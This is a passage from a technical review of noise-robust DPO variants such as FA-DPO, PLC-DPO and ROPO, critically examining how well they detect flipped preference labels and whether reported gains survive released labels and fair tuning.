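Xu and colleagues use the convergence theorem to justify alternating between the two models. But each theorem assumes what the other is meant to provide, and in training both are unknown. If each step fully minimised the shared loss while the other model stayed fixed, the loss would never rise. FA-DPO takes gradient steps on small batches, which do not guarantee even that. A low loss still would not show that the flip rates are right, since p = 0.7 with no flips and p = 0.9 with a 25% flip rate both give an average loss of 0.61. Further rounds would not move the models from the first solution to the second, because at p = 0.7 and ε = 0 neither model can lower the loss by changing alone.

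The outcome therefore depends on where the alternation starts, which in FA-DPO is the plain DPO warm-up. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, plain DPO learns p = q. Labels would then occur exactly as often as predicted, and the flip model's best estimate of every flip rate would be zero. FA-DPO can detect flips only because the warm-up stops earlier, or because the language model cannot fit the pattern of errors. This approach is reasonable if general signs of quality are easier to learn than the errors, but less so if annotators consistently make a simple mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, because the model may learn that mistake early.

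Xu and colleagues tested the warm-up on HH-Golden with 20% of the labels flipped, varying the number of batches per turn. The warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99% and win rates from 53–77% to 70–83%. They conclude that the flip model needs enough training before it can guide the language model. The result also fits the identification problem, because if p and ε both start at ½, the mirror-image solutions on either side are equally good. The warm-up moves the model towards the one in which most labels are right.

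In the injection experiments, the learned flip probabilities clearly separated flipped pairs from the others. This is encouraging, but the rule used to flip the labels made FA-DPO's main assumption close to true. For natural errors, existing corrections that let the error rate vary by example are largely heuristic, according to Pan and colleagues.

### Self-confirmation

A method that judges labels by the model's own margins can also reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose a model has learned from most of its data that detailed answers are better. On prompts that call for a single word, the labels correctly favour the short answer, but the model gives them a probability of only 0.01. These labels are the most useful for correcting the model, yet the mixture likelihood with ε = 0.1 gives them a gradient weight of 0.07 instead of DPO's 0.99, so training corrects the mistake far more slowly.

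With FA-DPO the mistake could spread, because the flip model would raise ε for every pair with a similarly large difference in length. If ε rose above ½, training would start to reverse correct labels, which would reinforce the mistake that raised ε. The problem would not show up in the loss, because reversing every true preference and replacing each ε with 1 − ε fits the labels equally well.

Cho and colleagues recognise this risk in PLC-DPO. The warm-up and the confidence gate hold back early corrections, and the first 20% of training contributes only 1.9% of the total correction weight. The method also measures margins against a frozen reference model, but Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this may not help when the trained model and the reference share the same errors.

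### How well PLC-DPO finds errors

Cho and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well the flip share identifies reversed labels. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip share than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20% of training labels flipped, the AUROC was 0.731. Lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left it almost unchanged at 0.734, which suggests that early mistakes did not compound.

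The average flip share was 0.473 for the flipped pairs and 0.197 for the unflipped pairs. Since there were four times as many unflipped pairs, they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of them must have contained natural errors, so not all of that weight was misplaced. But a detector with this AUROC is far too inaccurate to reverse individual labels safely.

To test the method on natural errors, Cho and colleagues compared the labels of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, with no injected flips, with the preferences of a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip share predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. This is the best evidence that PLC-DPO's margins contain information about doubtful natural labels. It does not establish that the labels were wrong, because the language model and the reward model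 may share preferences that differ from those of GPT-4, whose scores produced the labels. The same reward model is also the judge in most of the paper's win-rate comparisons.

Results were much worse when the experimenters flipped "hard" pairs:

| Share flipped | Average flip share, flipped pairs | Average flip share, other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
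| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

Three of the four AUROC values are below chance. At 5% corruption, PLC-DPO treated untouched labels as much more suspect than those the experimenters had reversed. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the overall flip share rises with the amount of corruption, from 0.265 to 0.470, but part of that rise comes from the untouched pairs. A method can detect that a dataset has become noisier without identifying which labels are wrong.

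The low values are difficult to interpret because the paper gives no rule for choosing the hard pairs and describes only random flips as noise injection. If "hard" meant only that the two answers were close in quality, the AUROC would probably be near 0.5, not 0.293. The hard pairs may have been those whose original labels already conflicted with a model's predictions. Reversing such a label would make it match the model's prediction, so PLC-DPO would class it as clean. At higher rates the experimenters would have to include easier pairs, whose reversed labels stand out more, which would explain why detection improves. Some of the hardest original labels may even have been wrong, so reversing them would have corrected them.

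Whatever the rule was, the location of the errors made a large difference. At the same 20% flip rate, the AUROC was 0.731 in one test and 0.493 in the other. Natural errors could resemble either kind. A slip on an easy pair contradicts the model's prediction and is easy to notice, while a wrong label that agrees with the prediction goes undetected.

PLC-DPO is even worse at detecting ties. Cho and colleagues mixed UltraFeedback pairs whose answers had exactly equal scores with ordinary pairs, and examined them with a model trained on the original data. The average tie share was 0.094 for the equal pairs and 0.084 for the others, with an AUROC of 0.619. The flip share separated the two groups slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.659, so the method tended to treat ties as possible flips.

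PLC-DPO's tie share responds just as weakly to disagreement in human labels. On MultiPref, the average tie share rose only from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.090 for divergent ones and 0.100 for those that most annotators called a tie. Even in that last group, PLC-DPO put 90% of its weight on one answer or the other being better. With 10,461 pairs, the differences are clearly statistically significant, but they are too small to change training much.

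## Do gains on injected flips carry over to labels as released?

Gains on injected flips carry over only partly to labels as released. Instance-aware losses nearly always gain more over plain DPO with injected flips than without them. On some datasets the gain disappears when no flips are added, and on others these losses do worse than DPO. The main exception is UltraFeedback, where PLC-DPO and ROPO beat DPO in the largest comparison with no flips added.

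The table below gives gains over DPO in percentage points. Xu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues tested every model against a common opponent, so the gain is the method's score minus DPO's. Xu and colleagues used the SFT model as the opponent. Liang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for chat, and the dataset's preferred summaries for TL;DR, a collection of summarised Reddit posts. Cho and colleagues and Qu and colleagues compared each model directly with a DPO model, so the gain is the win rate minus 50. Qu and colleagues publish a score from 0 to 2, and half of it is the win rate, counting each tie as half a win. Nectar and ORPO-mix are preference datasets that Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean.

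| Method | Tested by | Training data and model | Score | Gain as released | Gain with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | Accuracy | +4.8 | +18.9 (40% flips) |
| FA-DPO | Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | Win rate | −0.2 | +5.5 (40%) |
| FA-DPO | Xu and colleagues | HH-Golden, Pythia-1B | Win rate | +1.7 | +51.8 (40%) |
| ROPO | Xu and colleagues | HH-Golden, Pythia-1B | Win rate | −16.5 | +22.4 (40%) |
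| ROPO | Liang and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | Win rate | +0.5 | +5.0 (40%) |
| ROPO | Liang and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | Win rate | +8.4 | +12.7 (40%) |
| ROPO | Liang and colleagues | TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | Win rate | +22.0 | +44.0 (40%) |
| ROPO | Cho and colleagues | Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate against DPO | −24.1 | +19.3 (30%) |
| PLC-DPO | Cho and colleagues | Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate against DPO | 0.0 | +22.3 (30%) |
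| PLC-DPO | Cho and colleagues | ORPO-mix, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate against DPO | +0.9 | +19.5 (30%) |
| RE-PO | Cho and colleagues | Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate against DPO | −4.0 | +5.1 (30%) |
| γ-PO | Cho and colleagues | Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate against DPO | −2.3 | +0.3 (30%) |
| PACMR-DPO | Qu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | Win rate against DPO | – | +12.0 (40%) |

A method's win rate against DPO can rise without the method improving, because the flips also damage the DPO model. PLC-DPO's win rate on Nectar rises from 50.0% with the labels as released to 56.5% with 20% flips and 72.3% with 30%, which means that flips hurt PLC-DPO less than they hurt DPO.

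Cho and colleagues also tested models against a fixed opponent, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback as released. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, their smallest model had a win rate of 66.9% after PLC-DPO training on the released labels and 61.9% after training with 30% of the labels flipped. With the method they call rDPO, the win rate fell from 54.4% to 26.9%.

Oddly, PLC-DPO beats DPO even when nearly a third of its own labels are reversed and DPO's are not. For label correction alone to explain this, PLC-DPO would have to undo the added flips and some natural errors, using a detector that makes many mistakes. Luo and colleagues' instance-aware losses had a similar but smaller edge over DPO trained without injected flips. Some of the advantage probably comes from other differences between these losses and DPO, such as how far they let the margins grow.

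### A flipping rule that a model can learn

Xu and colleagues' injected flips are unusually favourable to FA-DPO. Their rule flips every pair above a threshold and no others, so it makes all the labels wrong in some kinds of pair and leaves the rest unchanged. A uniform correction cannot represent these errors. The argument that flips preserve the order of preferences also fails here, because it requires every pair's flip rate to be below ½.

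The baselines seem to have learned the rule along with the preferences. Suppose a model trained with 40% flips ranks the untouched kinds of pair as well as DPO does on released labels, and ranks the flipped kinds backwards. On HH-Golden its accuracy would be

0.6 × 98.9% + 0.4 × 1.1% = 59.8%

The five baselines scored between 56.8% and 62.0% on HH-Golden. The same calculation for UltraFeedback gives 53.6%, and the baselines scored between 47.7% and 54.1% there, with ROPO the highest. FA-DPO scored 98.8% on HH-Golden and 70.8% on UltraFeedback.

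That is strong evidence that a pair-specific rate can undo errors when most labels of a recognisable kind are wrong. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the response lengths. But the rule that injects the flips can use length too, and FA-DPO's flip model has the same logistic form as that rule. Natural errors look much less orderly. Reward models reject a larger share of labels on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs than on its helpfulness pairs, but the two rates are far from 100% and 0%.

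On UltraFeedback as released, FA-DPO again had the highest accuracy, at 73.05%. ROPO followed with 70.75%, then rDPO with 70.13%, DPO with 68.22% and cDPO with 67.20%. The win rates show no such advantage:

| Loss | Accuracy, as released | Win rate, as released | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.22 | 67.00 | 51.87 | 64.35 |
| cDPO | 67.20 | 66.65 | 53.93 | 67.05 |
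| rDPO | 70.13 | 65.60 | 47.67 | 57.80 |
| ROPO | 70.75 | 66.80 | 54.07 | 67.25 |
| FA-DPO | 73.05 | 66.85 | 70.77 | 69.80 |

With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 67% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so FA-DPO does not differ detectably from any other loss in the released-label column. Even with 40% flips, FA-DPO's win rate is less than 3 points above cDPO's, although its accuracy is almost 17 points higher.

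The experiments with and without injected flips also differ in other ways. Only the released-label run kept the near ties and used all six features. Xu and colleagues also fitted a separate flipping rule for each flip rate, which may be why FA-DPO's accuracy is lower with 10% flips (67.2%) than with 40%, even though more noise should reduce accuracy.

The reported UltraFeedback accuracies all come from test pairs whose scores differ by more than half a point, about 1,400 of the original 2,000. The labels on these pairs are more trustworthy than those on the excluded pairs, so the accuracies are easier to interpret. But the filter removes the doubtful pairs, where a noise correction has the most to correct. If the labels on the 600 excluded pairs were random, FA-DPO's lead over DPO would be 3.4 points on the full test set, compared with 4.8 on the retained pairs.

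For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Xu and colleagues publish results only with injected flips. On Llama, FA-DPO's win rate was 65.1% with 20% flips, against 64.5% for cDPO. With 40% flips, it was 68.5%, against 56.1% for the two best baselines. On Mistral, FA-DPO led the best baseline by 6.6 points with 20% flips and 14 points with 40%. The released-label evidence for FA-DPO, the only one of these methods with a content-dependent flip rate, therefore comes only from a model with one billion parameters.

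### Random flips and the cost of distrust

Liang et al., Cho et al., and Qu et al. flip labels at random. Random flips are unrelated to a pair's content, so the best possible estimate of the flip rate is the same for every pair. A gain in such a test shows that a loss works well on labels that conflict with the model's predictions, but it can't show that flip rates vary from pair to pair.

Coping with contradicted labels has a cost when most of them are correct. Liang and colleagues measured it by adding the parts of ROPO one at a time, using Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback:

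| Version | As released | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filter | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filter and new pairs | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

The loss and filter together raise DPO's win rate by 5.4 points with 40% flips but lower it by 1.2 points on the released labels. The full method finishes slightly ahead of DPO on the released labels only because it also generates new pairs, which plain DPO does not get. Its lead of 0.46 points is well within the sampling error for 805 prompts. The comparison is also weak because DPO's 90.60% is the published score of an existing model, Zephyr-7B-β, and not the result of a run by Liang and colleagues.

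ROPO's filter discards good data even when many pairs have been flipped. On TL;DR with injected flips, about 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses were flipped, compared with 34% of those with the highest DPO losses. This is a clear improvement in detection, but about 40% of the pairs ROPO would discard had not been flipped.

ROPO's gains on released labels are much larger elsewhere: 8.4 points for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, around 5 points for both models on Alpaca Comparison, another chat dataset, and 16 and 22 points on TL;DR. Liang and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the datasets contain a lot of natural noise. But the gains could also come from the new pairs, which train the model to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. This could help even if every original label were correct. The breakdown into parts covers only Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where the new pairs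 account for the whole gain.

The conference version of the ROPO paper adds four noise settings, which Liang and colleagues call practical, to the tests with random flips. They report that ROPO beats all the baselines in these settings too, and that its advantage increases with the noise rate. A genuine correction should help more as noise increases, but this also means that a test with 40% flips will overstate the benefit on a dataset with few errors.

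Gains from uniform corrections don't carry over either. In Liang and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback as released, rDPO was 3.6 points behind DPO with Mistral and 2.7 behind with Llama. With 40% of labels flipped, it was ahead by 0.6 and 1.9 points. On the released labels, cDPO trailed DPO by 14.3 points with Mistral and 6.5 with Llama. ROPO beat the uniform corrections on these labels, but so did plain DPO.

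Qu and colleagues' main comparisons all include at least 20% random flips, so they don't measure a gain on released labels that could be compared with the others. One useful control in these comparisons replaces the method's learned weighting network with a fixed weight equal to p, which turns DPO's gradient weight into that of the sigmoid loss, p(1 − p).

| Method | HH-RLHF, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | TL;DR, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
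|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 62.6 | 66.3 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Fixed weight p | 72.5 | 74.7 | 60.0 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 68.3 |
| PACMR-DPO | 72.4 | 80.4 | 62.0 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 74.8 |

These are win rates against DPO, with ties counted as half a win. The learned network clearly helps in two of the six columns. In the other four, the fixed weight comes within about 2 points of it. At 40% flips on HH-RLHF, the network barely distinguishes unflipped pairs from flipped ones (average weights of 0.519 and 0.498), yet the model has a 62% win rate against DPO. Most of that gain must come from something other than recognising which labels are wrong.

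### The largest comparison on released labels

Cho and colleagues trained several losses on five datasets without adding flips. They call the unmodified UltraFeedback "clean", although it still has its natural errors. The table shows average win rates against DPO trained on the same data. The figures for UltraFeedback, HH-Golden and Nectar cover three base models with seven to eight billion parameters, and those for the other two datasets cover only Qwen2.5-7B.

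| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 56.5 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 52.0 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 46.7 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | – | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | – | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 |

PLC-DPO is the strongest evidence for an instance-aware loss on real labels, because it is the only method that never falls below 50. It leads rDPO by 15 points on UltraFeedback but trails it by almost 5 points on HH-Golden. This rDPO may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' method, since Cho and colleagues cite a different paper for it. Xu and colleagues' rDPO did worse than DPO on HH-Golden as released, with a win rate against the SFT model of 77.3%, compared with 87.0% for DPO.

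The average for UltraFeedback gives equal weight to seven sets of test prompts, although the two smallest have only 80 prompts each. On the 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback itself, PLC-DPO's win rates were 58.8%, 56.8% and 55.6% for the three models, and ROPO's were within about a point of these. PLC-DPO's overall lead over ROPO comes entirely from the HH-RLHF prompts. Without those, ROPO averages 60.5% and PLC-DPO 60.2%.

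A reward model judged these answers, and reward models have their own biases. To check the results, Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the Qwen2.5-7B answers for 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, and for the 80 Vicuna prompts. PLC-DPO still beat DPO, but by less. It scored 56.8% against DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% on Vicuna, compared with 61.4% and 76.9% under the reward model on the full benchmarks. ROPO was again very close to PLC-DPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 56.5%.

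To test which part of PLC-DPO produces the gain on released labels, Cho and colleagues retrained their smallest model with one part missing at a time and averaged the win rates over four benchmarks. The full method scored 59.0%, compared with 57.6% without the tie state and 51.6% without the flip state. Lowering the weight of uncertain pairs without reversing them gave 53.4%. Reversal therefore seems to matter, even with no flips added. But the researchers chose these four benchmarks because they showed the effects of each part most clearly. The flip loss also responds to any margin well below the average, so it holds down the margins of many correctly labelled pairs. It may therefore help by restraining training as well as by correcting labels.

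Cho and colleagues also injected ties, another kind of doubtful label, by replacing up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored answers in random order. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%, while RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. This test may be closer to natural noise than reversing clear preferences, because many doubtful labels in released datasets belong to close pairs. However, PLC-DPO rarely identifies ties, and its tie state contributes little on released labels, so the gain probably comes more from its generally cautious treatment of low-margin pairs.

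With one virtual annotator, RE-PO amounts to the uniform mixture likelihood. Cho and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than DPO on both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025), the first version of Cao and colleagues' paper, however, reports that adding RE-PO to four existing losses improved results by up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Those are the best results among several combinations of losses and models, whereas Cho and colleagues' figures are averages. Even on AlpacaEval 2 alone, Cho and colleagues' RE-PO models had win rates of only 42.5% to 49.0% against DPO.

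Dr. DPO's results also look better in its own paper than in a later comparison. The method optimises for the worst plausible weighting of the training pairs, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, 2025) reports better results than DPO with and without noise, but Cho and colleagues found almost no difference on UltraFeedback as released. *DPO-PRO*, which proposes a lighter method of the same type, describes earlier versions as often too conservative. This would hurt performance most on data with few errors.

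### Weak answers in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF ought to be the most informative of these datasets, since people wrote its labels and nobody has improved its answers. PLC-DPO has the best score on it, 56.5%. But Cho and colleagues found that every method eventually made the model worse during training. They attribute this to the age of the dataset, whose responses are often worse than what the SFT model can already write.

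When both answers are weak, a correct label does not help much. Training towards the better answer can still make the model worse than it was at the start, and no estimate of the flip rate will prevent that. PLC-DPO took the longest to decline. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the baselines. It was also the only method whose best checkpoint before the decline had a higher reward-model score than the SFT model.

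This could mean that PLC-DPO removed the influence of wrong labels, or that its weaker updates on many pairs slowed harmful training. In the second case, DPO with fewer steps might do as well. A single final score can't distinguish the two explanations. A better comparison would use each method's best checkpoint, chosen on prompts not used for the final score.

### Accuracy on equally noisy labels

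On released data, the test labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, so a model can gain accuracy by repeating them. Xu and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback with 40% flips shows how large this effect could be. FA-DPO scored 70.8% on test labels without added flips. Suppose the same rule had reversed 40% of the test labels too, and that FA-DPO ranks both kinds of pair equally well. Its accuracy would then be

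0.6 × 70.8% + 0.4 × 29.2% = 54.2%

A model that learned the rule perfectly and otherwise ranked pairs as well as DPO on released labels would score 68.2%. The model that corrected the errors would look about 14 points worse than the one that reproduced them.

The same thing could happen on a small scale with natural errors. If GPT-4 overrates confident answers when it scores UltraFeedback, it does so in both the training and test pairs, so a loss that corrects this bias would have lower measured accuracy. FA-DPO's 4.8-point gain over DPO on released labels therefore shows that it better predicts GPT-4's clearer judgements, but isn't evidence that it corrects GPT-4's systematic mistakes.

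One possible reason is that FA-DPO gives less weight to near ties, which were in its training data but not in the test. A simple control would be plain DPO trained on the filtered 42,400 pairs with no flips. If it also reached about 73%, removing near ties by their scores would work as well as estimating a flip rate for each pair. Xu and colleagues do not report this run.

Accuracy on released labels is still useful for detecting overfitting. A model that has memorised random errors in its training labels will predict new labels less well, so when a robust loss scores higher by avoiding this, the improvement is real. But test labels can only show whether a loss has corrected a bias in the training labels if they come from someone who doesn't share that bias.

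### Better rankings, same answers

Ranking given answers and writing new ones are different tasks, and in Xu and colleagues' results DPO sometimes did well at only one of them. On HH-Golden with 10% flips, it ranked answers well but wrote poor ones. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, it ranked 51.9% of the pairs correctly, barely better than chance, but its answers beat the SFT model's 64% of the time.

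Part of the explanation is that DPO's margin measures the change from the reference model, not the trained model's own preference. Suppose the reference model assigns the better answer eight times the probability of the worse one, and training reduces this to four times. The ratio has halved, so the margin is negative and the pair counts as an error, even though the trained model is still four times as likely to write the better answer. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply while the model keeps much of its earlier preference for better answers.

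The opposite failure is likely when the two answers in a pair come from obviously different sources, as in HH-Golden. A model can tell the answers in most such pairs apart by general style, which is enough for high accuracy. But what it writes depends on the probabilities of all possible responses, including many unlike any training answer, and a positive margin doesn't directly limit the probabilities of those responses. Xu and colleagues suggest that the distinct sources encourage DPO to overfit.

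The judge may also use different criteria from the labeller. GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback reward helpfulness, among other things. The prompt that Xu and colleagues gave their judges mentions helpfulness at the start, but ends with an instruction to choose on harmlessness and honesty, with harmlessness as the highest priority. A model could therefore follow UltraFeedback's preferences more closely and win few extra comparisons under such a judge. FA-DPO's higher accuracy and unchanged win rate on released labels fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that its answers are no better than DPO's.

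## Do tuning and cleaner data explain the gains?

Most of the gains so far are over DPO run at a single hyperparameter setting and trained on data that still includes the doubtful pairs. A developer who put the same effort into tuning DPO, or into removing those pairs, might do as well without correcting for label errors.

### Eight losses after tuning

The most careful test of tuning comes from *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. Each model went through the same supervised fine-tuning before training on UltraFeedback as released. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each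 loss, in most cases with three or four learning rates. They ran this search on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and on Mistral-7B, then similar searches on maths problems with two Qwen2.5 models. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and, in the last column, for Qwen2.5-14B. The AlpacaEval 2 score is a win rate adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. The maths score, which needs no judge, is the average percentage of correct answers across six problem sets.

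| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, best run | AlpacaEval 2, mean of three best runs | Arena-Hard | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

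Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the other losses do about as well as DPO, or worse. ORPO's best run beats DPO's by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8, and ORPO's three best runs average slightly less than DPO's. With the 3-billion-parameter model, all eight losses scored within 1.1 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2.

Tuning a single parameter, β, could matter more than the choice between DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Adding and tuning it raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On Reddit summaries, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, to 87%. Comparing the original ASFT with a tuned DPO on that task would have shown a large gap, nearly all of it due to the missing β.

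Some differences remained. The four losses that score the responses separately trailed the others by about 5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the larger Llama model, and they trailed again with Mistral. Even among the losses that use the difference between the two responses' scores, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard with Mistral and IPO only 15.9%. Each AlpacaEval 2 score is also the highest from a tuning search that compared runs on that benchmark. The best of about 20 noisy runs is partly luck, and luck raises the best score more for a loss with more runs or more variable ones.

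None of the eight losses is a noise correction, so the study can't show that the advantage of FA-DPO or PLC-DPO would vanish after tuning. Two of them, IPO and APO-Zero, each share a feature with noise corrections. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the responses, much as cDPO has a fixed stopping point, and it did about as well as DPO. APO-Zero's gradient shrinks when the model strongly contradicts a label, but APO-Zero also scores the responses separately, which could explain its weaker results.

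### Best settings and typical settings

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected to the common practice of tuning one's own method and comparing its best version with a baseline at default settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset, tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, and searched widely over the settings of DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

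At their best settings, SimPO beat DPO in 51.1% of direct comparisons and lost 47.5%. When Ahrabian and colleagues instead compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO won only 44.3% of its comparisons with SimPO. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model. (SimPO also had 24 combinations of its own parameters in the search, against five values of β for DPO.)

A new loss can therefore beat DPO either by performing better when both are well tuned or by working well across a wider range of hyperparameters. The second advantage helps developers who can do only a few training runs. But SimPO had that advantage without any correction for wrong labels, so a robust loss that beats DPO at one shared setting may do so because it is less sensitive to hyperparameters, not because it corrects for noise.

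### One setting for every loss

Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.01, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and one pass through the data for every loss. This keeps the amount of training equal, but it doesn't ensure that the settings suit each loss equally well. They also defined three presets for PLC-DPO, compared them on the test benchmarks and used the most aggressive one for the main results.

A lucky choice of parameters does not explain PLC-DPO's gain over DPO. Six of its parameters were varied one at a time, with four values each, and Qwen2.5-7B was retrained for each of the 24 settings. Average win rates against DPO on three benchmarks ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. The default scored 58.3%, and 16 of the 24 alternatives did better.

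The DPO baseline used one setting throughout. Twenty-four runs would also have been enough to test every combination of six β values and four learning rates for DPO, about the size of the search Gorbatovski and colleagues ran. PLC-DPO's best setting scored 6 points above its default. If tuning improved DPO by a similar amount, most of the 8-point lead that PLC-DPO had at its default setting would disappear.

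The results for RSO suggest that there was room for improvement. RSO's main idea is to obtain better training responses by rejection sampling, not to correct labels, and Cho and colleagues trained all their baselines on the same preference data. These are average win rates against DPO on seven sets of test prompts, after training on UltraFeedback as released:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
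|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 46.3 | 46.4 | 45.5 |
| RSO | 51.7 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
| ROPO | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

RSO scores within about 3 points of ROPO on every model, and slightly higher on the smallest. RSO doesn't correct labels but can still beat DPO by 7 or 8 points at these settings, so a lead of that size is weak evidence that a method's gains come from handling wrong labels.

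A shared β is especially awkward for cDPO and rDPO, because the losses differ in when they stop increasing the margin. With ε = 0.1, cDPO stops at a margin of 2.2. Reaching that margin requires the log-probability gap between the two responses to change by 220 when β is 0.01, but only by 22 when β is 0.1. A β that suits DPO can therefore make cDPO stop too early or keep it from reaching its stopping point.

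If most margins stay near zero, the correction does almost nothing. Each loss then treats all pairs alike, and Cho and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which cancels most of the difference in scale between the losses. Once the margins spread out, rDPO may need a lower learning rate or fewer steps than DPO because its loss is unbounded.

The tuned comparison confirms that the best settings differ. For the larger Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best β to be 0.003 for DPO and 0.0003 for NCA, although both use the same log-probability ratios. DPO's own best value ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across models and tasks. (Their learning rates are not directly comparable with those of Cho and colleagues, who trained only a small set of added weights.)

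FA-DPO raises a similar question because Xu and colleagues do not report in the main text which ε they used for cDPO and rDPO. Both losses are identical to DPO at ε = 0, but on UltraFeedback as released, cDPO's accuracy was 1 point below DPO's and rDPO's was 2 points above. Either ε was not zero, or separate runs of the same loss differ by that much. The choice of ε matters even more with injected flips, because a correction for a 10% flip rate is far too weak when 40% of the labels are wrong.

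### Which rDPO?

A further problem in the PLC-DPO experiments is that the name rDPO is ambiguous. In their introduction, Cho and colleagues cite Chowdhury and colleagues for losses that assume a global noise rate, but in their list of baselines they credit rDPO to a different 2024 paper, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Ahrabian and colleagues call that paper's method R-DPO and describe it as length regularisation. It discourages a model from winning by writing longer answers and has no flip rate.

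The PLC-DPO paper doesn't make clear which loss its researchers ran. Its section on baseline settings names the sources they followed for several methods, but neither rDPO paper is among them. Cho and colleagues have released code that could show this.

In their tests with 20% and 30% random flips in ORPO-mix, the method they call rDPO had win rates of 40.2% and 41.5% against DPO trained on the same flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues designed their loss for random flips, and in other tests it kept up with DPO or beat it when such flips were frequent. The low win rates therefore weakly suggest that the method was a length penalty, but the noise correction with a badly chosen ε or learning rate could also explain them.

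If the "rDPO" baseline was the length penalty, the PLC-DPO experiments do not test Chowdhury and colleagues' correction. The remaining uniform corrections would be cDPO, which lost to DPO on all three models in the table above, and RE-PO with a single virtual annotator. Neither PLC-DPO's 15-point lead over "rDPO" on UltraFeedback nor the strong results of "rDPO" on HH-Golden would then be evidence about whether an instance-aware loss beats a uniform one.

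### Choosing ε without clean labels

A fair test of a uniform correction has to tune ε as well, and the obvious method fails. Researchers often choose a parameter by the loss on held-out data. Let A be a model's average DPO loss on held-out labels, and M its average margin. Reversing a label adds the margin to that pair's loss, so the two corrected losses are:

- cDPO: A + εM
- rDPO: A − εM / (1 − 2ε)

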